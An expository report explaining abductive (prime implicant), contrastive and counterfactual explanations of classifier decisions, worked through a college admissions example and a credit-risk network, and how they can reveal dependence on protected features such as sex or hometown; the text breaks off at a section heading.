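# Prime implicant, abductive, contrastive and counterfactual explanations of classifier decisions, and their use in detecting bias

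## Classifiers, protected features and what bias can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes such as "admit" and "reject". Abductive, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are exact accounts of why a classifier decided a case as it did. An abductive explanation, also called a prime implicant explanation, is a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever else is true of the case. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to overturn the decision while all other features stay the same. A counterfactual explanation is a specific alternative case, usually close to the original, that gets a different decision. Computer scientists derive these explanations from a logical description of the classifier and use them to look for discrimination. If sex or race is among the facts that guarantee a decision,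 that is evidence about how the classifier works.

Employers, lenders, universities and courts use classifiers to make decisions about people, and a classifier trained on past decisions can learn the prejudice in them. In *Machine learning fairness notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe the case of St. George Hospital Medical School, which built an automated screening system from records of earlier manual screening. The human evaluators had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among applicants who were not native English speakers. The system linked race, birthplace and address to a lower chance of acceptance, and the link persisted after those applicants' English had improved.

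### Classifiers as functions

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a decision, so the same description always gets the same decision. The description consists of features, such as exam result or sex. An instance is one complete input, such as an applicant described by a value for every feature. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, write κ for the function, so that κ(x) = c means that instance x receives decision c. They divide the features into a set P of protected features, such as gender and race, and a set N of unprotected features.

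A protected feature is one on which the decision should not depend. Mathematics does not determine which features those are, so a verdict of bias is always relative to a list that somebody drew up. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, take the list from the law, while Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, treat it as given at the start of each problem, whichever definition of fairness is then used. Choosing the features can be awkward. If gender is on the list, Cooper and Bousdira find it natural to add "on maternity leave", but they reject a rule that protects every feature with a logical tie to a protected one. Only people in employment can be on maternity leave, so such a rule could also protect employment itself, which gender does not constrain.

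### A little logic

The simplest classifiers to analyse are Boolean. Each feature is either true or false of an instance, and the decision is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). A designer can include a numerical feature, such as a grade average, by turning it into a yes-or-no question, for instance whether it is above some cut-off. A logical formula can express any Boolean classifier using very few kinds of symbols.

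A literal is a feature or its negation, such as E for "passed the entrance exam" or ¬E for "did not pass the entrance exam". A conjunction joins statements with "and" (∧) and is true when all of them are true. A disjunction joins them with "or" (∨) and is true when at least one of them is true. An implication, A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false, so if it holds for every possible instance, A guarantees B. Logical explanation relies mainly on implication, because facts guarantee a decision exactly when their conjunction implies it.

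Machine-learned classifiers rarely look like formulas, but researchers can translate some common kinds, including certain neural networks, into Boolean circuits that make the same decision on every instance. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) build their theory of explanation on such translations in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and one of their examples is small enough to work through by hand.

### The admissions example

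A college decides on applicants using four features: G (has a good grade point average, or GPA), E (passed the entrance exam), M (is male) and R (comes from a rich hometown). M and R are protected. The classifier admits an applicant exactly when this formula is true:

G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

In words, the applicant needs a good GPA and at least one of the other three features. Darwiche and Hirth write the formula in the equivalent form (G ∧ E) ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R), which shows three ways to be admitted, two of which include a protected feature. Negating the formula gives the condition for rejection, ¬G ∨ (¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R), which means that the applicant either lacks a good GPA or has none of the other three features.

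Four yes-or-no features allow 2⁴ = 16 instances. The classifier admits seven and rejects nine. The rejected instances are the eight without a good GPA and the one with a good GPA but none of the other three features. Later examples use three of these applicants.

| Applicant | Good GPA (G) | Passed exam (E) | Male (M) | Rich hometown (R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | no | yes | yes | admit |
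| Lisa | yes | yes | no | yes | admit |
| Nancy | yes | no | no | no | reject |

Bob and Nancy have the same academic record. Only their sex and their hometowns differ, and Bob gets in.

### One decision and the whole classifier

The question "Why did the college admit Lisa?" is about one instance. A good answer is that she has a good GPA and passed the exam, because the college admits anyone who meets those two conditions. The question "Whom does the college admit?" is about all sixteen instances, and its answers are general statements, such as "nobody without a good GPA is admitted" and "every man with a good GPA is admitted". *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) makes the same distinction between queries about particular decisions and proofs of global properties of a classifier.

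With four features, a reader can settle either kind of question by listing every instance. With thirty yes-or-no features there are more than a billion instances, and even a large sample of past cases leaves most of them unexamined, which is why proof is appealing. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues use formal reasoning in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* because earlier work on fairness lacked formal guarantees.

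A classifier can be biased even if many of its decisions are not. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes a biased decision on at least one possible instance. Bob's admission is biased because changing Bob's sex and hometown produces Nancy, whom the classifier rejects. Lisa's admission is not biased, because the classifier admits anyone with a good GPA and a pass in the exam, whatever their sex and hometown. If all of a college's applicants had passed the exam, the classifier would make no biased decisions there, but it would still be biased because the definition covers every possible instance.

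### Three families of fairness definition

"Bias" has other meanings in the literature, some of them more common. Cooper and Bousdira follow Verma and Rubin's *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018) in sorting definitions of fairness into statistical, similarity-based and causal ones.

Statistical definitions compare groups. The best known, demographic parity, requires the classifier to accept the same proportion of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision and A the protected feature. In an invented example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a classifier violates parity by accepting four of seven male job applicants (57%) but two of five female applicants (40%). Other statistical definitions also use the true outcome Y. One of these, equality of opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups among those for whom the positive decision would have been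 correct.

Similarity-based definitions require that individuals who are similar for the purpose at hand be treated similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave this idea its standard form, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different two people are with respect to the task, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which person x receives each outcome, and D measures how different two such sets are. The inequality limits the difference between two people's outcome probabilities to at most the difference between the people with respect to the task.

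Causal definitions concern what would have happened to the same person had their protected feature been different, including every knock-on effect of that change. The leading example is the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, under which a person's prediction must have the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to another group. Applying it requires a causal model, a set of equations specifying which features influence which. *CAFP* (2026), a paper on adjusting a classifier's outputs for fairness, notes that the knowledge needed to build such a model is often unavailable or impossible to verify.

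Most research on software fairness is about groups. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 56 papers out of 95 on group fairness, 36 on individual fairness and two on causal fairness. In other work, "bias" therefore probably means a gap between groups unless it is defined otherwise.

### Bias as dependence on a protected feature

The logical tests belong to the similarity-based family, and they use the narrowest notion of similarity in it. Two instances count as similar only if they agree on every unprotected feature, and they must then receive the same decision. Cooper and Bousdira state the condition for a whole classifier, where x_N stands for the values of the unprotected features in x:

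for all instances x and y, if x_N = y_N then κ(x) = κ(y)

In this report, fairness through unawareness (FTU) means that protected features never affect a classifier's decisions. The name is older than this use, and others, including Kusner and colleagues, use it to mean that the decision process makes no explicit use of protected features. A classifier can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, the formula (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ ¬M) mentions sex (M), but it is true exactly when G is true, so sex never affects the result.

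With such a narrow notion of similarity, nobody has to defend a measure of distance between people. Makhlouf and colleagues show how hard that can be with three job applicants, one with a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, one with a master's degree and a year, and one with a master's degree and none. It is not obvious whether the first is closer to the second than to the third, or by how much. But the narrow notion also covers fewer cases. A rule that accepted one applicant and rejected another with a marginally lower test score would pass the logical test, however arbitrary the cut-off.

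A decision is biased in this sense if it depends on a protected feature. This is different from groups having unequal outcomes, and either can occur without the other. Suppose ten men and ten women apply to the college in the example. Five of the men have a good GPA, and all five get in. Six of the women have a good GPA. Five of them passed the exam and get in, but the sixth, Nancy, did not pass and is rejected. The college has admitted half of each group, so demographic parity holds, yet it would have admitted a man with Nancy's record and hometown. If the college switches to the rule G ∧ E, no decision is biased, because the rule ignores sex and hometown. But if eight of the men and four of the women satisfy the rule, the admission rates are 80% and 40%.

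Dwork and colleagues had already objected to parity on the first of these grounds, giving examples in which the group figures balance but an individual is plainly treated unfairly. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example with five women and five men in which most of the statistical definitions hold at once. The classifier accepts three applicants from each group, but rejects the woman who has eight years' experience and the highest education level of the ten. Someone worried about a policy's overall effect on women will reasonably reply that the gap between 80% and 40% still needs explaining. The logical tests do not address that worry, because they take no account of how many people of each kind apply.

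Logical and causal definitions of bias can disagree, although both ask what happens when a protected feature changes. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Predicting from colour alone satisfies FTU because the model doesn't use race, but it overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the prediction corrects the error and makes it counterfactually fair. A logical test would flag the corrected model as biased, because two customers of different races with cars of the same colour now get different predictions.

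The opposite can happen in the admissions example. Suppose that rich hometowns pay for exam tutoring, and that Lisa would have failed without it. The logical test changes Lisa's hometown but holds the exam result fixed. Lisa still gets in, so the test finds no bias. Under the causal definition, Lisa would also have failed the exam with a different hometown. Lisa would then have exactly Nancy's features, and the college rejects Nancy, so the decision is biased. The exam result is partly a proxy for hometown here, because it is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one.

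## Abductive explanations: features that guarantee a decision

Lisa's good GPA and her pass in the exam together form an abductive explanation of her admission. They guarantee it whatever her sex and hometown, and neither the GPA nor the pass is enough alone. Her full description would guarantee it too, but it includes her sex and hometown, which are unnecessary.

### Prime implicants

A term is a consistent conjunction of literals, such as G ∧ ¬E. A term is an implicant of a formula if it implies that formula. For example, G ∧ E ∧ R is an implicant of the admissions formula, G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R), because the college admits everyone with a good GPA, a pass in the exam and a rich hometown. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. G ∧ E ∧ R is not prime, because G ∧ E is also an implicant.

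The admissions formula has three prime implicants: G ∧ E, G ∧ M and G ∧ R. Its negation, the condition for rejection, has two: ¬G and ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R.

An abductive explanation of a decision is a prime implicant that is true of the instance. It is a prime implicant of the classifier's formula if the decision is positive, and of the formula's negation if the decision is negative. We can explain the decisions on Bob, Lisa and Nancy by removing from the relevant list every term that is false of the applicant. Bob did not pass the exam, so we remove G ∧ E and keep the other two terms. In the table, each explanation is written as a set of literals.

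| Applicant | Description | Decision | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | G, ¬E, M, R | admit | {G, M} and {G, R} |
| Lisa | G, E, ¬M, R | admit | {G, E} and {G, R} |
| Nancy | G, ¬E, ¬M, ¬R | reject | {¬E, ¬M, ¬R} |

Nancy's explanation contains only things she lacks. It omits her good GPA because a good GPA never contributes to a rejection.

Every abductive explanation is also a general rule. The set {G, R} explains Bob's admission and Lisa's, and it would explain the admission of anyone else with a good GPA and a rich hometown. Two instances that share an explanation therefore always get the same decision, as Darwiche and Hirth prove. Instances can also get the same decision without sharing one. For example, a woman who has a good GPA and passed the exam, but is not from a rich hometown, is admitted as Bob is. Her only explanation is {G, E}, which does not apply to Bob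 because he did not pass the exam.

Features often have more than two possible values, and classifiers often have more than two classes. A definition by Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, covers those cases too. Let v be the instance, c its decision and X a set of features. X is a weak abductive explanation if fixing those features guarantees the decision:

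for all instances x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

X is an abductive explanation if, in addition, no smaller set contained in X has this property.

Even when a classifier is easy to read, its abductive explanations may not be obvious. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a decision, built from tic-tac-toe data. One instance has an X at the bottom right and top right, but not in the centre, top left or bottom left, and its path through the tree tests all five of these squares. With an X in both right-hand corners, the tree gives the same decision for all eight combinations of the other three squares. The only abductive explanation therefore consists of the two corner features, and the other three features on the path are unnecessary. Marques-Silva reports that the number of unnecessary features on a path can become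 arbitrarily large as trees use more features.

### Where the idea and its three names come from

The philosopher W. V. Quine studied prime implicants in the 1950s as a way to simplify logical formulas. Any formula is equivalent to the disjunction of its prime implicants, and dropping those that the others make redundant often shortens it. Explaining a decision, however, can require the terms that simplification discards. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y, which is redundant because whenever X and Y are both true, one of the other two terms is true whatever the value of Z. But if X, Y and Z are all true of an instance, {X, Y} is one of the two explanations of its decision, and a program designed for simplification may miss it.

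Researchers in artificial intelligence later applied prime implicants to model-based diagnosis, which uses a device's behaviour to work out which components could be faulty. Marques-Silva turns the explanation of a decision into a problem of this type by treating each feature as a component that works if it keeps the instance's value, and supposing that the classifier has produced a different decision. At least one component must then be faulty, since the original values would have produced the original decision. In diagnosis, a minimal set of components that cannot all be working is called a minimal conflict. Here, a minimal conflict is a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their values if the decision changes, which is an abductive explanation.

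The term "abductive" comes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who used it for reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In logic, abduction means finding a minimal set of hypotheses that is consistent with background knowledge and implies the observation. For a classifier, the observation is the decision and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms may be wrong, but the feature values are all known to be true, so the only question is which of them are enough to imply the decision.

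Marques-Silva traces the modern field to two teams that worked independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, translated probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams and defined two types of explanation. One, the PI-explanation (short for "prime implicant"), is a minimal set of features whose current state is sufficient for the classification. A feature's state can be its absence, so Nancy's three missing advantages count. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) started from abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, and their name for the idea became "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason", to distinguish it from the complete and necessary reasons they also defined. For Boolean classifiers, the three names mean the same thing.

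### Finding an explanation by deletion

Listing prime implicants is practical only for small formulas. A simpler method, the deletion algorithm, finds one explanation without listing any:

1. Start with all the instance's feature values fixed.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. If some instance with the remaining fixed values gets a different decision, restore the feature's original value. Otherwise leave the feature free for good.
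4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one test.

The values still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. According to Marques-Silva, the algorithm goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and some authors find it implicit in 19th-century writing.

The first part of the proof that the algorithm works is that the fixed values always guarantee the decision. They do so at the start, and the algorithm permanently frees a feature only if the remaining fixed values still guarantee it. The final set is therefore at least a weak abductive explanation.

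The final set W is also minimal. Fixing more features leaves fewer instances to check, so if a set of values guarantees the decision, every larger set that contains it does too. When the algorithm tested any feature t in W, the other values still fixed did not guarantee the decision. Those values included everything in W except t, because the algorithm never adds back a value it has dropped. W without t therefore cannot guarantee the decision either. Every smaller set contained in W lacks at least one such t, so it also fails. The same argument shows that a feature the algorithm keeps after testing cannot become removable later, so one test per feature is enough.

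Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, trace the algorithm on a loan applicant called Hawa. They trained a single-layer neural network on a simplified version of the German Credit dataset, which contains records of good and bad credit risks. Each of its ten features is 1 or 0, where 1 means above the median for a numerical feature and the most common value for a categorical one. Five features describe the applicant's circumstances: age (A), gender (G, where 1 means male), marital status (M, where 1 means single), job (J) and housing (H). The other five concern money: savings (S), the balance of the applicant's account (B), the amount borrowed (C), the purpose of the loan (P, where 1 means a car) and how long the applicant's last credit ran (D). Hawa's description is A, ¬G, ¬J, ¬H, ¬S, B, ¬C, ¬D, P, M, and the network classifies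 her as a good risk.

| Step | Value freed | Instances to check | Can the decision change? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | yes | restore |
| 2 | ¬G | 2 | no | drop |
| 3 | ¬J | 4 | no | drop |
| 4 | ¬H | 8 | no | drop |
| 5 | ¬S | 16 | no | drop |
| 6 | B | 32 | yes | restore |
| 7 | ¬C | 32 | no | drop |
| 8 | ¬D | 64 | yes | restore |
| 9 | P | 64 | yes | restore |
| 10 | M | 64 | no | drop |

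The result is {A, B, ¬D, P}. Hawa's age, her account balance, the short duration of her last credit and her plan to buy a car guarantee a good rating, whatever the values of the other six features. The number of instances to check doubles each time a feature is dropped, so with many features the algorithm needs a solver that can carry out step 3 without checking every instance individually.

"Whatever the other six features are" includes combinations that may never occur. Hawa is a single woman borrowing to buy a car, a combination that Sonna and Grastien treat as impossible elsewhere in the same paper, based on the dataset. The trace does not apply this restriction, so it includes every combination of values as a possible applicant.

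### The order of deletion

A decision can have several explanations, and the order in which the algorithm tests the features determines which explanation it finds. Suppose it tests Bob's features in the order GPA, exam, sex, hometown. It restores the GPA, because the college admits nobody without a good one. It drops the exam result and then sex, because a good GPA and a rich hometown are enough. It restores the hometown, because a good GPA alone is not enough, and finds {G, R}. If it tests hometown before sex, it drops the hometown, restores sex, and finds {G, M}.

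For Lisa, testing the exam before the hometown gives {G, R}, and the reverse order gives {G, E}. Only {G, R} contains a protected feature, so a single run can miss an explanation that is relevant to a test for bias.

The algorithm can produce any explanation, depending on the order in which it tests the features. It returns a particular explanation if it tests all the features outside that explanation first. It drops each of these, because the values that are still fixed include the whole explanation and so guarantee the decision. It then keeps every feature in the explanation, because the explanation is minimal. Whoever chooses the order can therefore influence the result. For example, testing protected features first keeps them out of the explanation whenever an explanation without them exists.

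An explanation can be minimal without being the shortest. Suppose a college admits anyone who passed the exam, and also any man from a rich hometown. A man from a rich hometown who passed the exam has two minimal explanations, {E} and {M, R}. If the algorithm first tries removing the exam, it finds {M, R}, the longer one. Sonna and Grastien point out that the algorithm does not guarantee the fewest features, and they accept explanations that contain nothing superfluous.

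### The complete reason

To avoid depending on the order, Darwiche and Hirth combine all the explanations of a decision. The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of its abductive explanations. For Bob it is (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R), or more briefly:

G ∧ (M ∨ R)

In words, Bob got in because he has a good GPA, and because he is male or comes from a rich hometown. This is the admissions formula without the exam, which played no part because Bob did not pass it. Lisa's complete reason is G ∧ (E ∨ R).

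Combining the explanations loses no information, because the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the explanations that were combined. The complete reason also shows when two people got the same decision on different grounds. If another applicant is admitted without satisfying Bob's complete reason, none of that applicant's explanations is true of Bob. This is the case for the woman who has a good GPA, passed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown.

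A necessary characteristic of a decision is a feature value that appears in all of its explanations. Bob's only necessary characteristic is his good GPA. Neither being male nor his hometown is necessary, because either could replace the other in an explanation.

With Boolean features, a value is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the decision. If some explanation omits the value, that explanation still holds after the change, so the decision stays the same. If every explanation contains it, the other values cannot guarantee the decision, since the deletion algorithm would otherwise find an explanation among them. The first step of Hawa's trace is a test of this kind, and it shows that her age is necessary, because freeing it can change the decision while the other nine values stay fixed. The trace does not show whether her account balance is necessary, because the algorithm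 had already freed four other features when it tested the balance.

Changing several necessary characteristics at once can leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the formula (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) and an instance in which X, Y and Z are all true. The only explanation for the positive decision is {X, Y, Z}, so all three values are necessary, and changing any one of them makes the decision negative. But if X and Y both change, the decision is positive again, with the new explanation {¬X, ¬Y, Z}. In general, if a decision stays the same after a necessary characteristic changes, none of its old explanations still holds.

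### "Because" and "even if"

Darwiche and Hirth say that a decision is made "because" of a set of feature values only if that set is the complete reason, meaning the only explanation. For example, the college rejected Nancy because she did not pass the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich hometown. In ordinary speech, we could also say "Bob got in because he has a good GPA and is male." But Bob's admission has two explanations, so no such statement is true of him in this stricter sense. Giving only one explanation would suggest that he would have been rejected without it.

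They also define statements of the form "the decision would stand even if ... because ...". Such a statement is true if, once the features named after "even if" are changed, the values after "because" are the complete reason for the decision on the altered instance. For example, the college would admit Lisa even if she had not passed the exam, because she has a good GPA and comes from a rich hometown. Without the pass, her description is G, ¬E, ¬M, R, and the only explanation for admitting her is {G, R}.

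A statement of this kind can include information that a single explanation leaves out. If the college told Lisa only that she was admitted because of her GPA and exam result, she would not learn that her hometown could have made up for failing the exam.

### Exact values and long explanations

An abductive explanation contains the instance's exact values, which works well for yes-or-no features but badly for numbers. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, describe a program that grades students on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project, each marked from 0 to 10. The final score is the larger of two numbers:

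0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and the project mark

A score of at least 7 but less than 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, so the weighted sum and the project mark are both 8 and the grade is B. One abductive explanation is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". It is correct because even with full marks in the exam and homework, the weighted sum would be 8.5. But it doesn't show whether a quiz mark of 4 or 6 would have made a difference.

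An inflated explanation replaces each exact value in an abductive explanation with a set of values that includes the instance's own. The decision must be the same for every combination of values from these sets, and no set can be enlarged without breaking that guarantee. The algorithm starts from an abductive explanation and goes through its features one at a time, adding values to each feature's set and undoing any addition that would allow a different decision.

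For the student, it raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2. It stops at 6.6, where the weighted sum can reach at most 8.98, because at 6.8 the sum could reach 9.04, which would earn an A. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project alone secures a B. With the same step size, the project mark can range from 7 to 8.8. The inflated explanation is therefore "quiz between 0 and 6.6 and project between 7 and 8.8", which gives the student far more information about how the grade came about.

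The method also works for categories. In another example, a program rates drivers for accident risk by age group and car colour, and rates a young adult with a red car as high risk. The abductive explanation is "young adult and red". The inflated explanation is "young adult or senior, and red, blue, green or black", which shows that the program treats young adults and seniors alike.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 38 public datasets, using random forests of 100 decision trees that vote on each decision. The method widened explanations on all but three datasets. Computing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, with averages for individual datasets ranging from 0.02 to 144.48 seconds.

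Widening the ranges does not reduce the number of features in an explanation. In these tests, abductive explanations contained on average 12.3 of the 21 features for a version of the German Credit data and 35.9 of 60 for a dataset of sonar signals. A guarantee that depends on a dozen conditions is still exact, but it is hard to understand and may apply to very few other people.

### No advice on what to change

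An abductive explanation shows what was enough for a decision, not what would be enough to reverse it. Sonna and Grastien regard it as a proof of why the decision occurred, and leave recourse (advice on how to get a better outcome) to counterfactual explanations.

The difference can mislead someone who treats an explanation as advice. Suppose the college rejects a woman who has a poor GPA, did not pass the exam and does not come from a rich hometown. One explanation is {¬G}, because a poor GPA guarantees rejection. If that is all she hears, she may spend a year improving her GPA and apply again. She will then have exactly Nancy's features, so the college will reject her again. Contrastive explanations identify which changes would be enough to get her in, and one can derive a full list of them from a full list of the abductive ones.

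## Contrastive explanations: features whose change alters a decision

The rejected woman at the end of the last section would not get in by improving her GPA alone, but she would if any one of the other three features changed too. The sets {G, E}, {G, M} and {G, R} are therefore the contrastive explanations of her rejection. Only {G, E} is much use to her as advice, since she can hardly change her sex or hometown, but the other two still show how the college decides.

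### The definition

Let v be the instance, c its decision and Y a set of features. Y is a weak contrastive explanation if changing only features in Y can alter the decision:

for some instance x, xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c

A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation of a decision if at least one instance that differs from the original only on features in Y gets a different decision, and no smaller set contained in Y has this property. An abductive explanation instead fixes the features in the set and requires every instance that shares their values to get the same decision.

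The table gives both kinds for four applicants. It lists features without their values, so {E} in Nancy's row refers to her exam result, which was a fail.

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | admit | {G, M} and {G, R} | {G} and {M, R} |
| Lisa | admit | {G, E} and {G, R} | {G} and {E, R} |
| Nancy | reject | {E, M, R} | {E}, {M} and {R} |
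| Woman with none of the four features | reject | {G} and {E, M, R} | {G, E}, {G, M} and {G, R} |

Bob would lose his place if he had a poor GPA. He would also lose it if his sex and hometown both changed, because he would then have Nancy's features. Changing only one of the two would make no difference, since the other would still get him in.

Any set of features that contains a contrastive explanation is a weak contrastive explanation, because the extra features can keep their values. If the extra features change too, the decision may stay the same, just as it can when two necessary characteristics change at once.

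### Why this outcome and not that one?

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of a contrastive explanation from Tim Miller, a computer scientist who brought social science research on explanation into artificial intelligence. It quotes Miller's observation that people ask "why event P happened instead of some event Q". Nancy probably wants to know why the college rejected her instead of admitting her, and each of her three contrastive explanations answers that question.

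When a classifier has only two classes, the only alternative to its decision is the other class. With three or more, we can ask why an instance is not in some other class, or why it is not in a particular one. Ignatiev and colleagues call an answer to the first question a basic contrastive explanation and an answer to the second a targeted contrastive explanation. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, X and Y, and three classes. An instance is in class 2, but changing X moves it to class 1 and changing Y moves it to class 3. Both {X} and {Y} are basic contrastive explanations, but only {Y} explains why the instance is not in class 3.

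Ignatiev and colleagues find a targeted explanation by reversing the deletion algorithm. They start with every feature free and require the decision to be the target class. They then fix each feature in turn at the instance's value, and free it again if fixing it makes the target class impossible. The features still free at the end form the explanation.

### The duality theorem

A hitting set of a collection shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no smaller set contained in it does the same. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any decision:

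- the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations;
- the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

Bob's contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}. A set that hits both must contain G and either M or R, so the minimal hitting sets are {G, M} and {G, R}, which are Bob's abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both abductive explanations are {G} and {M, R}, the contrastive explanations.

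The proof turns an explanation problem into a set of contradictory statements. In Bob's case, four of the statements describe him: he has a good GPA, he did not pass the exam, he is male, and he comes from a rich hometown. The set also contains the college's rule and the false claim that the college rejected him, so the statements cannot all be true. The rule and the false claim must stay in the set, but we can withdraw any of the four statements about Bob.

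A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a minimal set of withdrawable statements that contradicts the permanent ones. "Good GPA" and "male" form an MUS, because the college never rejects a man with a good GPA. An MUS rules out every decision except the actual one, so it is an abductive explanation.

A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of statements whose withdrawal removes the contradiction. "Good GPA" is an MCS on its own. Once we withdraw it, Bob could have a poor GPA, and the college would reject him. An MCS is therefore a contrastive explanation.

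After we withdraw some statements, the rest are still contradictory exactly when they include a whole MUS. To remove the contradiction, we must therefore withdraw at least one statement from every MUS. The sets that do this are the hitting sets of the MUSes, and the minimal ones are the MCSes.

Conversely, the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes. Withdrawing statements removes the contradiction exactly when the withdrawn statements include a whole MCS, so the contradiction remains exactly when we keep at least one statement from every MCS.

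Raymond Reiter had already established this relationship in model-based diagnosis in the 1980s. An MUS corresponds to a minimal conflict, and an MCS to a minimal diagnosis, which is a smallest set of faults that would explain the device's behavior. Marques-Silva therefore identifies contrastive explanations with minimal diagnoses.

The theorem covers only basic contrastive explanations. In the three-class example, the targeted question "why not class 3?" has the single answer {Y}, but the abductive explanation of class 2 is {X, Y}, whose minimal hitting sets are {X} and {Y}. Darwiche and Ji get the targeted answers by explaining why the instance is not in class 3, rather than why it is in class 2. The value of Y alone guarantees that the instance is not in class 3, so the two kinds of explanation match again.

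### Consequences of the duality

A feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, so if any feature is removed from it, the remaining features no longer overlap with at least one contrastive explanation. That contrastive explanation must contain the removed feature. The same argument works with the two kinds exchanged. A check for whether a protected feature plays a part in a decision can therefore use whichever kind of explanation is easier to find.

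The duality also extends the earlier result about necessary characteristics to features with more than two values. Every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so if a contrastive explanation has only one feature, every abductive explanation must contain it.

A complete list of a prediction's abductive explanations can be used to generate its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, which makes it possible to check a list. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a textbook classifier that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "skip" if the item is long or is a short follow-up by an unknown author, and "read" otherwise. It therefore predicts "read" for a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author. They give "short and new" as the only abductive explanation for this prediction.

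By the duality, there is another abductive explanation. Changing the length alone alters the prediction, so {length} is a contrastive explanation. Changing the thread and the author together also alters it, but changing either alone does not, so {thread, author} is a second. The minimal hitting sets of these two contrastive explanations are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The set {length, author} is the missing abductive explanation, and it is correct because the classifier predicts "read" for every short item by a known author.

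### Necessary reasons

The complete reason for Bob's admission shows both kinds of explanation, depending on how we write it:

(G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R) = G ∧ (M ∨ R)

The left side is a disjunction of his abductive explanations. The right side is a conjunction of two clauses, G and M ∨ R, which contain the features of his contrastive explanations. A clause is a disjunction of one or more literals. An implicate of a formula is a clause that the formula implies, and it is prime if removing any of its literals leaves a clause that the formula does not imply. Darwiche and Ji proved that the contrastive explanations of a decision are the prime implicates of its complete reason, just as the abductive explanations are its prime implicants.

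Contrastive explanations are not the prime implicates of the classifier's formula, as Marques-Silva points out. The admissions formula, G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R), has the prime implicate E ∨ M ∨ R. Bob's contrastive explanation is the smaller set {M, R}, because he did not pass the exam, so E is already false.

Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". An instance must keep at least one value from each necessary reason for the decision to keep any of its original grounds. They call two instances congruent if the values they share guarantee the decision on both. Changing every value in a necessary reason always produces an instance that is not congruent with the original, so it gets either a different decision or the same one on other grounds.

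If the features are yes-or-no, flipping every feature in a contrastive explanation always changes the decision. By definition, some change to these features alters the decision, and because the set is minimal, that change must involve all of them. Each feature has only one other value, so flipping them all is the only such change.

A necessary characteristic, in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, is a necessary reason that contains a single value. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "necessary" differently. Its global necessary reasons describe a whole class instead of one decision, and the classifier assigns a different class to any instance that lacks them. A good GPA is necessary for admission in this sense.

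### Features with more than two values

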